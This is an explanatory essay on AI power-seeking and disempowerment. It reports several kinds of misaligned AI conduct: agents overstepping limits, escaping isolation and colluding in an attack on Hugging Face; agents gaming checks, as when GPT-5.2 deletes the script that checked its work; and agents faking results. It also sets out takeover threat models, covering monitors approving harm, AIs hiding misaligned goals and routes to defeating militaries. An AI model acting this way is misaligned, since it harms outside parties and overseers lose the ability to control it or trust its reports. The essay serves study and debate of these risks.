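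Järviniemi and colleagues measured each effect as a change in the odds of an unsanctioned act. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent and a rate of 33 per cent to about 50 per cent. They then calculated how much of the predictable variation in behaviour came from the strategic features:

share = (A − B + C) / 2C

A is the improvement in prediction from using only the strategic features, B is the improvement from using only the other features, and C is the improvement from using all 12. If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the strategic features improve prediction by 60 on their own and by 50 when added to the others. The average of 60 and 50 is 55, which is 55 per cent of C, so the strategic features' share is 55 per cent.

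The share was between 30 and 70 per cent for most models and averaged slightly over half. Strategic features therefore matter, but so does much that has no strategic meaning. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear whether one half should count as high or low. They found no trend in the share as models became more capable.

More capable models tended to respond more strongly to a conflict of goals. The effect was especially large in the newest Claude models, but much of it came from a scenario where a user asked the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase. When there was a conflict, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, even though time was short. That counted as unsanctioned behavior because the email wasn't sent, but the models may simply have been cautious.

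Agents in *Propensity Inference* were about as likely to take the unsanctioned act whether or not it would work. This seems to contradict *Instrumental Choices*, where usefulness mattered a good deal. The results may differ because the two studies varied different things. In *Instrumental Choices*, the shortcut helped the agent do what the user had asked, and the agent could see this by using its tools. In *Propensity Inference*, the act often served some other end, such as keeping the AI in use, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that their cues about whether it would work were fairly subtle. Together, the results are more consistent with agents working out how to complete their assigned tasks than with agents pursuing plans of their own.

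Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about a mistake that may affect older demonstrations. Researchers might threaten to replace a model, adjust the scenario until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and find that it misbehaves less. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the model wants to survive, because they tuned the scenario with the threat in place, so almost any change was likely to reduce the misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also had to adjust their own settings, because at first they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour. To make this mistake less likely, they tried each adjustment on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

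### The Hugging Face incident

Outside such experiments, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined how agents behave inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made them highly robust. The companies could withdraw without explanation and remove non-public information, so this wasn't a fully independent audit.

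METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises its work from March to June, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation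 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get it to pass them, and that stealing answers seemed to be a lesser aim.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the agents' behaviour well. METR found that they misunderstood how the scorer worked but recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. They joined because they expected the information to help the whole group and tended to help other agents. In its own account, OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

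The agents gained access beyond what their tasks authorised because it might help them succeed, which meets both the definition of power-seeking in *SysAdmin* and the everyday one. This holds even if they only wanted to pass a test, since Bostrom's paperclip maker doesn't want resources for their own sake either. Access to another company's computers would also be useful for many other goals, so it gave them "power to" in the ordinary sense.

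It is less clear that the agents wanted to keep power. An agent that wants access for one purpose has no reason to keep it afterwards unless it expects that power to be useful later. The attack lost momentum within about a day, which METR attributes partly to a lack of results that would help with the scorer. That suggests a narrow purpose, but many of the agents' runs had also ended by then, so nobody can tell what those agents would have done with more time.

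The agents also did not consistently protect themselves. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This does not fit well with a strong drive for individual success, although Bostrom had noted that a software agent might accept the loss of one copy if others kept pursuing its goal.

The incident resembles the experiments in that many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, much like the agents in *Instrumental Choices* whose approved route didn't work. But it was far more serious than anything in the experiments, because the agents worked together for days and harmed an outside company. It doesn't directly contradict METR's statement about long-term power, but it shows that agents can do serious harm without seeking it. Agents have overstepped in other cases too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause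 investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Without answers to those questions, we can't know whether this was an unusual failure or an early form of the power-seeking that Carlsmith describes.

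### What low rates leave open

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or act out what it takes to be a fictional scenario. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but they could count only awareness that the models stated. In one of the 11, a Gemini model suspected that the task was a safety test and took the shortcut anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues found more awareness in recent Claude models and say that this makes those models' results harder to interpret. METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks when it assessed how agents inside companies might behave.

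Low rates also add up. If an agent oversteps in 1.43 per cent of tasks and the tasks are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.0143)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76

One would expect about 14,300 cases in a million tasks. Most would be minor if they resembled those in *SysAdmin*, where an agent might just start the wrong task. The cases cluster in particular models and tasks, so some users would see many and others none. The calculation can also mislead because agents that communicate can draw one another into the same misconduct, as the July incident shows.

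It is harder to say what today's rates imply about more capable agents. By Tarsney's reasoning, an agent with little chance of taking control has little reason to try, so good behaviour now could be due to this as much as to good values. The tasks were also short. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing agents over days or weeks, which would give them time to build up control and use it.

*SysAdmin* also gives some reason to think that making agents more useful could make them overstep more. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record of the seven models, with no confirmed power-seeking, and it never looked at the files that would have let it cheat on its tests. But it usually gave up on a hard task after four or five attempts, and it completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks in any condition, compared with up to 75 per cent for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 kept trying, and when it couldn't set up a server properly,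 it deleted the script that checked its work. Customers will usually prefer an agent that doesn't give up. METR describes the prototype behind most of the July attack as "highly persistent".

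## Sudden disempowerment and the balance of power

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Speaking only for himself in a series of lectures, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said the attack followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The main differences, he said, were that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take complete control.

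Even an ambitious agent might not try to take over, either because it expects to lose or because it can do well enough by cooperating. Whether sudden disempowerment happens therefore depends on the balance of power between AI agents and the people and other AI systems that would resist them.

### From wanting power to trying to take it

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith sets out what must be true of an AI before it would "go rogue", meaning seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He groups these conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

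The conditions on agency are about planning. The AI has to be able to search for plans and choose between them, and a plan has to drive what it does. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't meet the second condition if it isn't choosing its words for their consequences. The AI also has to stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and going rogue has to be among the plans it considers.

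To be motivated to seek power, the AI has to care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers but not have time. Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that meet these conditions or come close, because customers will want AI systems that can run a company or help one grow over five years. He also thinks people could get a lot of useful work from systems that don't meet them. Checking code for hidden weaknesses, for example, doesn't require long-term goals.

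Carlsmith is less sure about incentives. He now thinks that writers on AI risk, including himself in 2021, relied too loosely on instrumental convergence. Showing that an AI has *some* reason to seek power isn't enough, because going rogue also has to be better, by the AI's own standards, than the best alternative. He compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on four things:

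- how content she is with her job;
- how much she wants $10 million in those circumstances;
- how much she minds lying and stealing;
- how much she fears getting caught.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

Some invented numbers show how these considerations combine. Let p be the AI's chance of success, s the value it places on succeeding, f the value of trying and failing, and c the value of complying with what people want. An AI that maximises expected utility will make the attempt if

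p · s + (1 − p) · f > c

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, this simplifies to p > c. An AI that values compliance at 0.6 will try to take power if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, while one that values compliance at 0.9 will try only if its chance is above 90 per cent.

| Situation | Value of complying | Value of success | Value of failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
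| Starting case | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | above 60% |
| The AI is more content to comply | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | above 90% |
| It would have to share power with other AIs, or break rules it cares about | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | above about 86% |
| It has more to lose by failing | 0.6 | 1 | −1 | above 80% |
| It is content to comply and success is worth less | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | no chance is high enough |

Developers can therefore reduce the danger without making an AI that they would trust with unlimited power. They can change what the AI wants, which Carlsmith calls *motivation control*, or what it is able to do, which he calls *option control*. Better security and monitoring make an attempt to seize power less likely to succeed. Giving the AI more of what it wants in its ordinary work makes complying more attractive to it. Societies prevent crime in a similar way, by making it difficult and by teaching children that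 it is wrong. Carlsmith is much more wary of making a failed attempt worse for the AI, for both ethical and practical reasons.

People can also make a takeover attempt more attractive to an AI by threatening it. *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig, 2023) argues that earlier writers neglected the possibility that an AI would attack because it saw humans as a threat to its existence. If an AI cares about surviving and expects people to delete it, compliance might be worth only 5 per cent as much to it as a successful takeover, so even a 10 per cent chance of success would be enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

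Nobody can currently measure such values in a real AI system, and a real system may not weigh its options so precisely. But the calculation helps to interpret Thorstad's bank example, in which even a successful robbery is worth less to him than his ordinary life. An AI that disliked taking power that much would be safe whatever its chance of success, while one that was merely content with its situation would be safe only as long as its chance stayed low enough.

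### Decisive strategic advantage

An AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its technology and other strengths are, in Bostrom's words, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature on AI risk assumes a somewhat stronger version, in which a superintelligent AI could take over very easily and in many different ways.

This assumption removes most of the reasons not to attempt a takeover. Failure is so unlikely that the AI hardly needs to consider it. Its scruples also matter less, because it can look for a route that doesn't violate them. An AI with a firm rule against lying might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't classify as lying. A slight preference for having taken over is then enough. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and compliance at 0.99. If its chance of success is 99.9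 per cent, it will make the attempt. The very weak reasons to seek power that Sharadin described could therefore be enough to make such an AI dangerous.

Carlsmith calls power-seeking *easy* if an attempt would be highly likely to succeed, and *non-easy* if it would have a real chance of success but could well fail. For example, someone might get away with robbing the local drugstore, but the risk of arrest still affects the decision. When power-seeking isn't easy, the argument for expecting a takeover requires much more detail about what the AI wants and what else it could do. Tarsney's results about near-absolute power led him to a similar view.

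The first superintelligent AI wouldn't obviously have a decisive advantage. Carlsmith finds such an advantage disturbingly plausible if AI improves extremely quickly. But slightly weaker AI systems would already exist by then, and people could have used them to strengthen computer security and monitor the new system. Competing developers would probably have powerful systems too. Still, his best guess is that even a barely superintelligent AI could easily break through today's best efforts to contain it.

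Relying on other AI systems for protection is also dangerous, because those systems might go rogue too. An AI assigned to monitor another could approve behaviour it knows is harmful. Or if one company's AI goes rogue and people ask a second company's AI for help, the second might also stop obeying them, without any agreement between the two AIs. Carlsmith uses the term *global vulnerability* for any situation where humans would have a real chance of permanently losing control if they failed to restrict their AI systems and those systems chose to seek power. He thinks this will be much harder to avoid than a single AI with a decisive advantage.

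A takeover by several AI systems requires more things to go wrong than a takeover by one. All the necessary systems have to be misaligned, and if they work together, each has to prefer a share of the power to what it could get by dealing with humans. Copies of one model are likely to have the same faults, and models that different companies trained in similar ways may have some faults in common. But even copies might not share a goal if each wanted power only for itself.

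### Whether AI could defeat a modern military

A government can use force against an AI, so a complete takeover requires overcoming or neutralising the government's armed forces. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) considers three ways an AI might do this. The AI could seize the military's weapons, build its own, or get leaders to order their forces to stand down, for example through threats.

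Jake Steckler once commanded a military company with about $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Military equipment is generally guarded, disconnected from the internet and operated by people. The armed forces are also slow to replace it. American nuclear command systems, for example, used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019. Steckler thinks an AI could overcome any one of these obstacles but probably not all of them, especially since people would become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

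Christiano is far more worried. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In his lectures, he discusses the advantages AI systems might have in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Both estimates are one expert's judgement, and the second is about what AI will be able to do rather than whether a takeover would happen.

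Steckler's evidence counts most strongly against the idea that AI could hack its way into control of today's weapons. It matters less if an AI develops new kinds of weapons or persuades commanders not to use the ones they have. Steckler is right that the obstacles on each route multiply, but an AI may have several routes. If three routes each had a 10 per cent chance of working and were independent, at least one would work 27 per cent of the time. They aren't independent, though, because an alert government would make all of them harder. Much therefore depends on whether AI becomes very capable before governments can react, and the military's slowness in buying equipment is weak evidence about that.

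### Dangerous attempts that cannot succeed

Carlsmith's framework treats going rogue as a rational choice. His earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), assumed that the AI would see at least a realistic chance of success and would be reasonably good at judging that chance. If so, keeping the chance low should keep people fairly safe.

In *Misguided power-seeking*, Brad Taylor (2026) drops this assumption and argues that training could give AI models a tendency to seek power whether or not power would help them. Reinforcement learning might strengthen such a tendency directly, or a model might take on a character that seeks power. AI models may also be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a step helps a larger plan. A model could therefore carry out a dangerous attack as part of a plan that has no plausible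 chance of giving it power.

Suppose a model values compliance at 0.6 and believes it has a 70 per cent chance of taking over, when its real chance is 1 in 10,000. It will try and almost certainly fail, but it might shut down a hospital's computers along the way. Making the model less likely to succeed won't deter it unless it notices the difference. Taylor concludes that this danger will arrive earlier than the danger from rational power-seeking and that developers should put more effort into option control, which limits what a model can do and so helps even when the model misjudges its chances.

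The Hugging Face attack partly fits this description. The agents were good enough at hacking to break into another company's computers, but they misunderstood the scorer they were trying to game. They weren't attempting a takeover, so the attack isn't the kind of plan Taylor describes, but it shows that an agent can be very capable at one step of a plan and badly wrong about what that step will achieve.

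### Bargaining instead of fighting

If compliance isn't worth enough to an AI, people could offer it more. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines when such an offer could prevent a violent conflict. He considers AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with ours, and are about as powerful as humans. He uses the *bargaining model of war*, which political scientists developed to explain why countries sometimes fight even though war harms both sides.

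Suppose AI and humanity are competing for resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share d and the winner gets the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is p, it can expect p(1 − d) from war, and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side can expect 0.4. Any agreement that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war, so the AI's share could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Such a range exists whenever war destroys something and the two sides agree about their chances of winning.

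The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose humans think the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning, while the AI puts its own chance at 80 per cent. The AI expects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from war, so it won't accept less. Humans expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so they won't give the AI more than 0.44, and no deal is acceptable to both.

Goldstein thinks humans and AI are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody can tell from an AI's score on a multiple-choice test how it would do in a war, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. People who assume AI will always be docile might think they were certain to win. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff. Better measurements of AI capabilities would help, provided both sides believed them.

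### When one side expects to grow stronger

An agreement can also fail when both sides know exactly how strong they are. If AI is getting stronger, it may later demand more than it agreed to. Humans who foresee this might start what political scientists call a *preventive war*, attacking while they still have the advantage. One of Goldstein's examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

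To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose there are two periods, with resources worth 1 to divide in each. A war costs each side 0.2, and whoever wins a war in the first period gets the resources in both. The AI's chance of winning is 0.2 now and 0.9 later. If humans fight now, they can expect

2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4

If humans wait, they get at most 1 in the first period, even if the AI lets them have everything. In the second period, the AI could expect 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves humans with at most 0.3 in the second period and 1.3 across both, so they do better by fighting in the first.

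| | Humans get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.4 | 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Peace, with the AI free to demand more later | at most 1.3 | at least 0.7 |
| Peace, with a binding promise to share equally later | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both sides would be better off with a binding promise than with a war now. But by the second period, the AI could expect to gain more from breaking its promise than from keeping it. The AI might also attack first because it knows that humans have a reason to do so.

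Goldstein suggests limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow. In the example, if the AI's later chance of winning were 0.7 instead of 0.9, it could expect only 0.5 from fighting in the second period. Humans could then get up to 1.5 by waiting, so an agreement would be possible without a binding promise. Goldstein adds that sudden increases in power are more dangerous than gradual ones because they leave less time to adjust an agreement, and that AI capabilities may sometimes jump.

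Some of the things humans and AI would bargain over are themselves sources of power. An AI that agrees to let people switch it off becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and one that people allow to improve itself becomes stronger. Goldstein therefore thinks compromise on these questions would be unusually hard.

The example also assumes that humans already know the AI's goals conflict with theirs. A misaligned AI that expects to become stronger has good reason to hide this conflict, since early discovery would set it back. Humans might also be able to protect themselves in the first period without a war, by shutting the AI down or by not developing stronger systems, which would be much less harmful. But Christiano warns that shutting AI down would be harder than it sounds.

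### Whether AI systems are one side

The model treats "AI" and "humanity" as two parties, each able to make decisions and control its own members. In a discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one commenter found it plausible that a single, powerful agent with no concern for people would try to take control. The commenter thought the outcome would be hard to predict if AI systems were less coordinated or less misaligned.

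Goldstein answers this kind of doubt by describing how AI systems might organise themselves. They could start with strikes at the companies that use them, pool money through cryptocurrencies, vote online and eventually tax one another to pay for protection. He also points out that most wars today are civil wars, so AI systems could fight without a state. These possibilities are speculative. They also make the bargaining model harder to apply, because if thousands of AI systems act separately, a promise by some of them doesn't bind the rest.

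Humans are also divided. A company might keep making its AI stronger after a government had promised to stop, and one country might make a deal with AI systems that another country rejected. Goldstein would like to create similar divisions among AI systems by giving them very different designs and encouraging them to identify with existing countries. That might make it harder for the systems to unite against humans, but it could also leave no one able to make peace on their behalf.

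### Whether promises could bind

Bostrom suggested that an AI could make keeping its promises a final goal. This could solve the problem in the two-period example, because the AI would keep to an equal division even after it became stronger. But humans would have to be able to check that it had really adopted the goal, and Goldstein stresses how little anyone can tell about an AI system's plans by looking inside it.

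Humans would have trouble making believable promises too. A government might promise not to delete an AI if it reveals that its goals are misaligned, but doing so would make the AI much easier to delete. The AI would need some reason to think that courts, voters and later governments would honour the promise.

Goldstein proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts, which would encourage trade and make peace more valuable to both sides. He and Peter Salib, a law professor, discuss the idea further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). These rights could make some human promises more credible, since an AI could rely on a general system of courts and contracts that people already have reasons to maintain. The drawback is that they would also give AI systems resources, and therefore power. Goldstein's suggestion of giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, has the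 same drawback.

### Whether trade survives a large gap in power

A small benefit from trade could prevent the war in the two-period example. Suppose trade gives each side an extra 0.05 in every peaceful period. In the second period, the AI would accept 0.65 of the resources, because trade would bring its total to 0.7. Humans could then get the remaining 0.35 plus 0.05 from trade, for a total of 0.4. With up to 1.05 from the first period, peace would give them up to 1.45, compared with 1.4 for fighting now.

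If the AI no longer needed anything from humans in the second period, trade would stop. The AI would again demand 0.7, leaving humans with at most 1.05 + 0.3 = 1.35, and they would again do better by fighting early. Trade therefore keeps the peace only if both sides expect it to remain useful. The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares has a similar implication, since its agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from force.

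Goldstein accepts that his analysis doesn't apply to AI systems vastly stronger than humans. As the gap in power grows, conflict does less harm to the stronger side, and people who step on an anthill have no need to negotiate with the ants. If the AI had a 0.99 chance of winning a war and would lose the equivalent of only 0.01 of the resources by fighting, humans couldn't count on keeping more than 0.02 of them. The bargaining model therefore gives the most reason for hope while neither side can easily defeat the other. Bargaining offers little protection against an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, unless that AI cares about people or keeping its word.

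### How much people would lose

A conflict need not be a fight to the end. Goldstein illustrates the choice between limited and total war with a simple game in which both sides do best if both hold back:

| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.1 each | humans 0.3, AI 0 |
| **Humans fight a limited war** | humans 0, AI 0.3 | 0.4 each |

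Holding back is the better choice for humans only if they think the AI is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, and the AI faces the same calculation. Countries have often limited wars by relying on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein fears that humans and AI would lack such boundaries. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could agree to spare in return for the safety of their own. AI data centres may even be in human cities, where an attack on them would kill many people.

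One can object to Carlsmith's 2021 argument by distinguishing kinds of disempowerment and asking whether the worst kind will happen, an objection Thorstad credits to the philosopher Adam Bales. An AI might escape a company's control, take over the company, or rule the world, and people could recover from some of these losses. Carlsmith also separates limited losses of control from full-scale ones. An AI that manipulated its own training could keep its developers from changing its values but still be unable to take over the world.

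The same distinction applies to the outcomes of bargaining. In the two-period example, humans who kept the peace could get at most 0.3 of the resources in the second period. They would have much less power than the AI, but if there were enough resources for everyone and the agreement lasted, they might live better than people do today. A takeover that killed most people would be a catastrophe, and on most views so would one that kept people alive but left them permanently unable to influence how an indifferent AI treated them. An argument that AI will become more powerful than humanity doesn't show which of these outcomes to expect.

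## Gradual disempowerment, in society and in individual use

In a takeover, AI agents would have to overcome people who resist them. People could also lose their influence without such a conflict, if the institutions that run society stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment and argue that slow, steady progress in AI could be enough to cause it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. But these institutions also run on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. They suspect that this dependence may do more than elections to make governments serve people. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

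*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that institutions have not always treated people well. Governments have seized property and revoked rights, and ideologies have driven people to genocide. But all these systems relied on people, which left people with some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI could do everything that people do for an institution, this limit on how badly institutions treat people might disappear.

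### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to paying for labour. People therefore provide most of the demand and much of the supply. Most people spend what they earn from work, so if AI did the work, less money would reach households, and companies would have less reason to make what households want.

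Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to decide what to calculate. AI may eventually do both. Companies that insist on human approval for every decision could then lose business to faster rivals. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, and few such requirements apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason to train for it, which speeds up the replacement.

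People might not get much warning from wages. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task.

The same paper quotes the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on what an economy without people might look like. Companies automate their own work, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because the deals go through faster. Eventually these companies supply one another with everything they need. They then have no workers or customers whose wellbeing affects their profits, so they have no business reason to protect people.

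### Culture

People both create and consume culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs a little like living things that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and currencies, spread because they are useful. Harmful ideas can spread too, but an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with their communities. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, an ideology could do more damage without dying out, because it would no longer need human followers.

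The paper's early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character with a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it shows that AI can contribute to culture, but not that culture can evolve without a human audience.

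AI could also make culture evolve faster. A company could use AI to test thousands of versions of a message and keep whichever people found hardest to resist. Societies took decades to learn about spam and addictive social media, and they might have much less time to learn about persuasive AI companions. Many people would have good reason to use these companions because they lack a patient and affectionate listener.

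### The state and its revenue

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and obey the law without constant coercion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these needs gave states a reason to extend schooling and political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education under autocratic rule helped bring about democracy two generations later. AI could weaken that incentive by generating tax revenue, taking over policing, and drafting and interpreting the law.

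A tax example shows how the change could work. Suppose a government taxes all income at 30 per cent and spends 10 on a training programme that raises wages by 50. The higher wages bring in 15 in tax. The programme pays for itself, so even a government that cared only about money would want it. If AI later does most of the work, the same programme might raise wages by only 5 and bring in 1.5. The government might then get a better return by spending the 10 on power stations for data centres.

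Citizens would also lose bargaining power. In the invented figures below, total revenue is 100 in both cases, and a strike affects only the tax on wages.

| | Most revenue comes from wages | Most revenue comes from AI profits |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from taxes on wages | 80 | 10 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers strike | 8 | 1 |
| Government's net gain from the training programme | 15 − 10 = 5 | 1.5 − 10 = −8.5 |

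The government might still pay for training because voters demand it or ministers care about people. But it loses a reason to do so that applies even when ministers are selfish and voters are inattentive.

Something similar already happens in *rentier states*, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay little tax are less involved in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that AI will have a comparable effect on states and companies worldwide. It describes organisations automating their work from the bottom up until even exceptional talent has no economic value. Social mobility then stops, and what matters is who owns capital and controls AI. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago argues that powerful actors would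 then get no return on things like education that prepares people for jobs.

The comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because an oil state still needs human police and officials, whom AI might replace. But it doesn't show that every country would respond to AI revenue the same way. A LessWrong comment on *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who wrote that economies and institutions shape each other. A country with independent courts and competitive elections might spend AI revenue very differently from one whose government developed around oil. The history of rentier states is evidence of a pressure on governments, but it's uncertain how strong that pressure would be elsewhere.

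*Position* (2026) argues for a "token tax" on AI use (tokens are the pieces of text that language models process) and urges governments to pass one before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for public services, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI for its income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using some of the revenue from AI taxes to subsidise human participation in important sectors. This addresses the problem more directly because institutions would still need people, though only as long as governments kept paying the subsidy.

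### How one loss leads to another

The economy, culture and the state influence one another. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion influences governments. This might keep all three in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread in the same ways. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to sway both lawmakers and public attitudes. An AI company could lobby against rules that protect human jobs, and the workers it replaced would have less money to oppose it. The company would then grow richer and could lobby even more.

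Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. If a government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people can afford what they need again, but they depend on the government, while the government no longer depends on them. Giving officials the power to restrict manipulative AI content would let them influence what people think. Making the government follow public opinion more closely would reduce that danger, but would also give anyone who can manipulate public opinion more power over the government.

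This is why Kulveit and colleagues don't think it is enough to make each AI system do what its user wants. Imagine ten company owners who can each replace their staff with AI. An owner who does so gains 3, but each of the ten owners loses 0.5, because customers have less to spend and society becomes less stable. Whatever the others do, replacing staff is worth

3 − 0.5 = 2.5

to the owner who does it. If all ten do it, each ends up with

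3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2

Unless the owners could make a binding agreement, a perfectly loyal AI adviser would tell each of them to go ahead, and all ten would be worse off even though no AI system was misaligned.

With these numbers, the owners themselves regret the outcome. In reality, owners might gain while their former employees bore the losses. The owners would then have no reason to want an agreement, and the problem would be a conflict of interest between groups of people.

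The same competition exists between countries. A country that restricts AI to protect its citizens' influence may give up economic growth. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least say.

### Ownership, votes and law

People might keep their influence even if nobody needed their work, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, proposes that agents act through a kind of company it calls an A-corp. It responds to the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

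Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. If the answers were too complicated for voters or politicians to check, winning an election wouldn't give anyone much control. Governments would also lose less by taking rights away from people who contribute little revenue.

Until now, a government that wanted to ignore an election has needed officials, police and soldiers to cooperate, and has had to worry about strikes. The objection is therefore strong while people still do these jobs, but it weakens if AI takes them over, because elections would then depend mainly on law and habit.

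Owning shares in AI companies could also give people an income without work, though people who live on their wages would first have to acquire shares. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership doesn't protect anyone's power when technology is changing quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is a good reason to doubt that today's owners will keep their share of power, but much weaker evidence that they would become poor. It also differs from the case of AI because the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to machines.

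### Whether people would notice and resist

AI could also help people protect their influence. An assistant might explain a long bill to a voter, warn her that it would weaken the courts and put her in touch with others who object. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep up with automated institutions. In the example of the ten companies, such delegates could negotiate an agreement and check that each company kept to it.

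The agreement would still need enforcement, and an eleventh company could undercut the rest. Businesses that profit from automation might also have better advisers than the people who want to slow it down. Citizens who need AI to understand what their government is doing would depend on that AI. Oberman's standard for power counts only what people can guarantee for themselves no matter what their adviser tells them. By that standard, these citizens could be well represented and still have little power.

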